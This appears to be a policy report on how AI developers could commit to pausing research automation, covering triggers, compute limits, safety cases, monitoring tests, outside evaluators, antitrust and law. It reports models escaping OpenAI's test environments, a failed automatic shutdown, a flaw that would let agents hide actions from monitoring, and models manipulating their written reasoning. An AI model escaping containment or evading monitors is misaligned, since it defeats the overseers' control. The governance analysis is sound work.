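A full stop gives them the most time. It is also simple, because nobody has to decide which experiments count and a company has no permitted work to move its compute to. It also makes sense when a company doesn't know whether its models are under control, as after the escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

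A full stop could end work that safety researchers need. Pachocki wants to combine a slower pace with more work on alignment and monitoring, because advances in safety have been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. It helped make models follow instructions and was also key to training the first AI assistants. An exemption for safety research would let a company continue this kind of work by calling it safety. It is easier to set a total limit and let the company decide how much of it to use for safety.

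A board should be more willing to honour an early trigger if the pause is smaller, but a smaller pause also achieves less. In the invented numbers from the last section, an early full pause has an expected benefit of 40 and a loss of 10, so it is worth 30 whenever the board honours it. Slowing to half pace, with half the benefit and a loss of 5, is worth 15. It is the better promise only if the board would honour it more than twice as often as the full pause. That is impossible if the board would honour the full pause 70% of the time, but quite plausible if it would honour the full pause only 40% of the time.

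However, the benefit may not shrink in proportion. If most of the danger comes from using new, poorly understood models to train their successors, a pause that prevents only this could provide well over half the benefit, though it could provide much less if researchers can easily switch to a slightly older model.

### Vague conditions for resuming

When OpenAI stopped work in September, it promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A board that wants to resume can become confident within days, so a pause with this kind of condition can accomplish little.

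A condition can also be too hard to meet. Nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so if a pause had to last "until the company has proved the model safe", the board would probably abandon it as it became more expensive rather than pause indefinitely. The voluntary slowdowns that Pachocki hopes for would last "until shared safety bars are established". A company that adopted this as its condition for resuming work could do all its own safety work and still have to wait for its competitors to agree. The shared bars also don't exist yet. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal whose first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open both the threshold and how to pass it.

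### Safety cases

The most common proposal is that work should resume when the developer has an adequate safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training, where it matters more for research automation.

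*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure, which starts before the company begins or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contained and monitored. Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

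Under the guidelines, training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must have a plan ready for pausing every related run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

The vetoes are valuable because a single doubtful leader can prevent a run. But everyone who holds a veto works for a company that falls behind if it waits. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

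Even an imperfect safety case can make a release condition more precise. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) shows this with the run that escaped in September. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The escape disproved the first assumption, and monitoring had underrated some other attempts. Asking for evidence that each assumption now holds is much more specific than asking whether OpenAI feels confident, and an outsider can do it. Zinner also notes that the published summary of the safety case did not cover how to stop a run after an alert, which was the step that failed.

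A safety case can also cover too little. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to address risks they can't control. A case for a single training run could be sound and still leave out what the finished model will do as a researcher. A case that had to cover every rival's response would be impossible to write. For a pause over research automation, a sensible boundary would include the new model and all the research the company plans to give it.

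Westover doubts that this will work today. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. He also sees a smaller risk that safety cases would delay work for too long. These are strong reasons not to make a safety case the only release condition, though the dissent and the written assumptions would still be useful.

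### Monitoring, outside review and a fixed date

Reliable monitoring is easier to test than safety as a whole. After OpenAI suspended staff access to its long-running model, it built new monitoring and replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, and then restored limited access.

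An outside evaluator could run a larger version of this test by planting serious violations among the agents' normal work. A monitoring system that misses 1% of violations has less than a 5% chance of catching all of 300 planted ones, while a system that misses 0.1% has about a 75% chance. The planted violations have to resemble those a real model would attempt, which is getting harder to arrange. According to Pachocki, OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it and at thinking without it.

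Outside review can catch what the company overlooks. Reuters reports that a pilot review by METR and the safety group Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October. A release condition should therefore require reviewers to look for flaws and check the repairs before the company decides to resume.

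A fixed date is the only condition that guarantees a pause will end, but a company can meet it by waiting and fixing nothing. It therefore works best for the most burdensome part of a pause, with the other conditions applied to a less burdensome part that the company can sustain for longer.

### A model clause

The clause below combines a limit on research compute with a six-month lag for new models. By the rough method used earlier, the lag reduces a multiplier of 1.7 to about 1.2, and halving the compute reduces it further to about 0.85, half the original pace. The developer falls about 2.6 months behind in three months. After that the compute limit ends, and the lag alone puts the developer another half a month behind each month, less than a third as fast as it would fall behind in a full stop. It would fall behind faster if rivals sped up. The developer can continue public releases under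 its usual safety rules, so that it still has revenue.

The date assumes the closest rival follows the slower of the two growth curves and reaches a multiplier of 3 in September 2027. A board that expects the faster curve should set the date at 1 January. If AI already leads more than 40% of a company's research, the company should use only a date.

> The pause begins 14 days after the outside evaluator finds that AI leads at least 40% of the company's research and that human time per finished project has halved since the company made this commitment. If the evaluator has not found this by 18 May 2027, the pause begins on 1 June 2027. The board cannot postpone it. For 90 days, the company limits compute for experiments and research agents, across all its models, to half the average of the previous three months. Safety research counts towards the limit. The company also uses no model for AI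 research until six months after that model's training ended, though it may study newer models. The board decides when to end this six-month rule, but only after at least 90 days and once the evaluator has confirmed in writing that three conditions are met: the company has published a safety case for using its newest models in research, with a written dissent; its monitoring has caught and stopped all 300 serious violations that the evaluator planted; and the evaluator has checked the repair of every serious flaw it found.

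## Making the commitment hold as the cost of pausing rises

The model clause in the last section bars the board from postponing the pause, but the board could still repeal the clause, much as Anthropic dropped its promise in February before it fell due.

A notice period gives some protection. Suppose a company adopts the clause on 1 January 2027. If it must give three months' notice of any change, a board that expects the pause can give notice in late February and be released from the clause before 1 June. With twelve months' notice, the company cannot be released before January 2028, four months after the limit on compute would have ended.

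The board could shorten the notice period too, unless somebody outside it can object. Anthropic's board, for example, could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over amendments. At present, the board only has to consult the trust. A company could also sign a contract with an outsider. *Who Can Say No?* recommends this as an intermediate step between publishing a promise and passing a law. The outsider needs the right to sue and a reason to use it. A cloud provider that earns money from the company's research has little reason to enforce a pause.

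A company may still face political pressure over a promise it has withdrawn. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting each company's past promise to pause and threatening action in the Senate. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise, which the company had dropped six months earlier. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and observes that OpenAI had just restricted Astra but had no interest in an extended pause.

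Besides making a promise harder to rewrite, three things can make a company keep it. Rivals can pause too, which lowers the cost of pausing. Somebody can raise the penalty for breaking the promise. Or the company can give the decision to an outsider. The table uses the invented late trigger again, where the board sees a benefit of 20 and a penalty of 5, and a joint pause is assumed to halve the cost. Some cost remains because contracts still fall due and some developers will stay outside any agreement.

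| Measure | If pausing alone costs 40 | If pausing alone costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Broken: 40 against 25 | Broken: 80 against 25 |
| Rivals pause too | Kept: 20 against 25 | Broken: 40 against 25 |
| Penalty of 20 instead of 5 | Kept: 40 against 40 | Broken: 80 against 40 |
| Both | Kept: 20 against 40 | Kept: 40 against 40 |

A measure that is strong enough today can therefore fail after another year of automation. The table may underrate joint pauses, because a board should also see more benefit in a pause that stops its most reckless competitor. An outsider with the power to stop the work wouldn't have to weigh the company's losses, but as those losses grew, the company would fight harder to keep anyone from having that power.

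### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* still describes one of the most detailed schemes for a joint pause. Under this scheme, when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training it, holds back its release, restricts access to similar models already on sale and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure from that developer, a public announcement or an auditor they share. They then do the same with their own similar models until everyone has suitable precautions.

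The scheme has four versions. The weakest relies on public pressure. In the others, developers make a collective agreement, have a single auditor test all their models, or are legally required to test and pause.

The scheme would need changes to work for research automation, because a failed test concerns one model, whereas automation builds up across a whole company. The scheme also leaves "similar" undefined, and it recommends less confidently that developers stop related research than that they stop publishing it. A footnote advises developers to plan how to use idle chips for other projects during a pause. This is reasonable if the danger lies in one model, but OpenAI's shift of compute away from Astra in August suggests that research would continue at nearly full speed. A joint limit on research compute would fit the problem better.

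The developers would also have to agree on whose progress triggers the pause. If everyone must stop when the first company reaches the trigger, the leader keeps its lead during the pause. If each company stops only when it reaches the trigger itself, followers catch up while the leader waits. Leaders will prefer the first rule and close followers the second. The developers are more likely to agree while nobody knows who will be ahead when the trigger is reached.

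Developers who don't join limit how long a joint pause can last. If the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones, as in the estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, a pause joined by every leading closed developer could last about four months before an open model caught up. It could last longer if the open developers depend on copying the leaders.

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Geoffrey Irving rejects this description in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the situation is already so dangerous that a developer would be rational to stop alone, and that one company's stopping makes it easier for others to stop. In the terms of the honouring test,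 he thinks the benefit of pausing now exceeds the cost, even without a penalty or agreement. Mowshowitz did not agree, but he was much less confident of that than he had been two weeks earlier. Even if Irving is right, a board that disagrees with him will want to know what its rivals are doing.

#### Pledges by researchers

Researchers could also make the commitment themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier developer sign. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would keep their names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish a running total for each company without identifying it. A survey of employees would settle *K* and *N*.

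Requiring enough signatures at *every* company makes the pledge safer to sign but much less likely to take effect. The proposal provisionally lists seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each independently had a 70% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it is only about 8%. Without the two Chinese companies, it would be 17%. The real chances would be linked, since people may be more willing to sign when they see the totals rising at other companies.

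Employees who sign might also lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse consequences. Nobody has yet found a risk-free way to verify where signatories work without alerting their employers.

Research automation weakens this device in particular. A walkout slows a company only to the extent that the company needs its researchers, and the proposal acknowledges that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major effect. AI led 26% of the research at Anthropic in August, so a large walkout would still have stopped most of the work there, but it would stop far less if AI led 90%.

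### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to pause is an agreement to produce less, which antitrust law exists to prevent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists an agreed pause as a useful form of cooperation between AI developers, but it also lists restrictions on output among the main legal concerns about such cooperation. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies from cooperating even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

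A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could argue that a short pause run by an independent evaluator differs from a ban on price competition, but their lawyers would be unlikely to recommend testing that argument with the largest companies in the industry as defendants.

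The law is less of an obstacle to some other arrangements. A company can adopt its own trigger without consulting anyone. It can probably share test methods and accident reports more safely than plans for when to train its next model. A promise to stop "if our competitors stop" is riskier, since a court could read it as an invitation to agree. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that a shared auditor would avoid some of these concerns, because competitors wouldn't have to talk to each other. The auditor would help less if it were just passing on their agreement.

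Felstead wants Congress to pass a law modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing, or regulators to issue guidance. In a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposes a faster route. He would use an agreement like those under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out voluntary agreements sponsored by the government. The companies would form a consortium to share security practices, pay for independent verification and enforce a protocol for coordinated slowdowns. This depends on the administration wanting the companies to slow down. A government could also order them all to pause, and they would then need no agreement.

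### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September. First, each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, who would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He doesn't insist on this order.

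The most progress has been on the first step. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, and *Who Can Say No?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed OpenAI to the same. METR had already spent months inside Anthropic, and the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. Progress on the second step consists mostly of declarations. Anthropic took its 30 November measures on its own, and no group of developers has agreed to a common limit on the pace of research.

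Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors are backed by an authority that can give orders, whereas an AI evaluator can warn the company or publish its concerns, and the company can continue anyway. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes a supervisor with the authority to stop work, which companies could grant by contract before any law required it. Banking supervision, it notes, also began by agreement among the banks. The paper also calls for the stop to be tested under independent observation, which is sensible after OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.

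#### What an outside review can establish

An outsider with access to a company's private figures can correct its public account. METR, for example, worked out from Anthropic's figures that AI's effect on the company's research was closer to a doubling than the public wording suggested. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so the public has to take a good deal of METR's judgement on trust.

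METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with access to unpublished evidence can therefore correct a company's account of itself in ways that readers of the public report cannot.

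Even a sound review goes out of date as models improve. *Who Can Say No?* reports that a scientific panel set up by the UN warned that preventing a critical incident now does not ensure control over more capable systems. If progress is 1.7 times as fast as before, a company makes about five months of progress at the old pace in the three months after a review. A developer that relies on such a review to keep working should say how much further progress the review covers and stop relying on it once progress exceeds that amount.

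#### What employees may tell an evaluator

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them what is going on. *Who Can Say No?* proposes giving anyone who objects to a decision the same protection as a worker on a Toyota production line, who can pull a cord to stop the whole factory and must not be punished for it.

That protection is harder to define when the objection involves confidential material. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher for what they told an evaluator. The company could say it was enforcing its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher could say that informing the evaluator was part of the job.

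Both accounts could be partly true. A company that hosts evaluators still has secrets to protect, including security flaws that an attacker could use, and it can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens other employees. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't have to rely on employees guessing what they may disclose. A contract could list the records the evaluator is entitled to see, name the staff who must answer its questions, and forbid the company from punishing anyone for answering them.

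### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the research models that a large frontier developer uses internally as well as the ones it sells. The developer must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human control. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life.

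Under SB 53, a clear pause commitment becomes legally enforceable when a large developer writes it into its own framework, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer breaks that framework. The law does not let the state order a pause, and the developer can still amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also less than 0.01% of the $13 billion that Anthropic's compute agreements might cost each quarter. And because the state can enforce only the commitments a company has made, a cautious lawyer may advise making fewer.

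The law protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

Amendments agreed when the governor signed New York's RAISE Act brought it largely into line with California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that ban would have allowed a company to continue its research internally.

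The EU AI Act has larger penalties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

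It is less clear that these powers apply to a model used only for research. The act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The act's code of practice comes closest to a legal duty to pause. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria. None of the three laws has a trigger based on how much research AI is doing, and none clearly allows a regulator to stop a company from automating its research.

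### Which calls for shared limits name a trigger

Several groups asked for something stronger during 2026. In June, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify its trigger, but they did not propose one. In July, employees of frontier developers signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow development later, not for a pause now. Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. That is a serious limitation for someone who wants an early trigger, because the slowdown would begin only after the multiplier had risen a good deal.

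In September, 22 national leaders, foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last function resembles a trigger, but they didn't specify a threshold, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. Neither the United States nor China signed the statement.

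In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, that governments should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. An immediate limit would need no trigger. He also warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

On 9 November, leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models "including during training and internal use". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration was too weak. Any pause needs a working shutdown mechanism,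 but the declaration leaves each company to decide when to use it.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, with progress measured by perplexity. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI gave no number, and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

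| Call | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, June | None proposed | A verified joint pause |
| Pacing the Frontier letter, July | None | The ability to slow down later |
| National leaders, September | "Capability thresholds", unspecified | States meet |
| Paris declaration, November | None | Companies maintain shutdown mechanisms |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Loss of the ability to monitor models; no level given | No further progress without safeguards |

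Downes's dismissal seems too harsh, since OpenAI has at least identified what the first threshold should depend on. But monitoring could remain adequate while automation raised the multiplier to 5, and by then a developer would lose a great deal by stopping, so OpenAI's trigger is not early enough. The company's other plans also work against an early pause. The first of the three main goals in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, includes building an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement loop.

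According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it must, but that shared safety bars need outside enforcement. If OpenAI means this, it could publish, without waiting for anyone, the level at which it would hold back on its own.

### The case against shared limits

The usual objection is competition with China. In September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, described the American president as saying that the only thing that matters is beating China. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) quotes him in an account of several Western leaders' attempts to build AI controls without much help from Washington. Amodei wants the democracies to keep their lead and thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely. Without such an agreement, one among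 American companies would last only as long as their lead over Chinese developers, unless America's compute advantage proves as durable as Parrack expects.

This objection is much stronger against a year-long halt than against a 90-day limit on part of a company's research. It also doesn't justify American companies racing one another within the lead they already have.

Verification may be the harder problem. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 agreement in which the two superpowers agreed to open their missile sites to each other's inspectors. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting chips wouldn't show how they are used, because the same chips can serve customers or run research agents. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that can verify how chips are used, to make a deal between America and China possible. Within one country, embedded evaluators with access to a company's records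 could do much of this verification sooner, though they might miss research that the company ran on rented chips under another name.

Shared limits could also concentrate power. If the current leaders agree on who may build what, they can protect themselves from newcomers while calling it safety, and a government that can halt every developer can favour one of them. Altman and Brockman propose limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also write there that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Mowshowitz accepts that there are reasons to worry about any group with the means to steer AI development, but he argues that leaving nobody in charge won't keep power dispersed if one company's AI gets many generations ahead of everyone else's. Whether that happens depends on how much a lead helps a company extend it, which is still uncertain. If it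 helps only a little, the critics have the stronger argument.

A narrow rule would reduce the danger. A limit on research compute that applied only above a high level of spending would exempt small developers, and an expiry date would force the companies and the government to justify renewing it.

### What has to come first

Some of these protections become harder to obtain as automation advances. An evaluator needs records of how people worked before AI took over more of the research, and nobody can recreate them later. A company will also give up more by accepting a twelve-month notice period once it expects to want its freedom within the year. Both are within the power of a single company, which could adopt them in January 2027 along with the model clause by adding terms like these:

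> The company may weaken this commitment only with the consent of a trust that is independent of its management, and only 12 months after publishing the change and its reasons. The outside evaluator has continuous access to compute records and unreleased models, and may publish a finding that the pause has begun or that the company has broken it. The company may not reduce the evaluator's access or punish any employee for helping the evaluator. Twice a year, the evaluator watches the company run a test shutdown.

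Antitrust clearance takes longer and depends on a government. If work on it began in January and took six months, the closest rival's multiplier would have reached about 2.7 on the slower of the two curves fitted to Anthropic's figures, and 4.8 on the faster one. The date in the model clause, 1 June, would have passed. A company therefore can't make its first pause conditional on an agreement with rivals. It has to choose a pause small enough to bear alone, such as the one in the clause.

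A longer pause would require the other companies to pause too. The companies could start now by asking the government for antitrust clearance and agreeing on how to measure research automation, which should raise fewer antitrust problems than agreeing to stop. Once they had clearance, they could set the level of automation at which they would all pause. If they wait until after an accident to start, they will have to negotiate all of this while at least one of them is pulling ahead.
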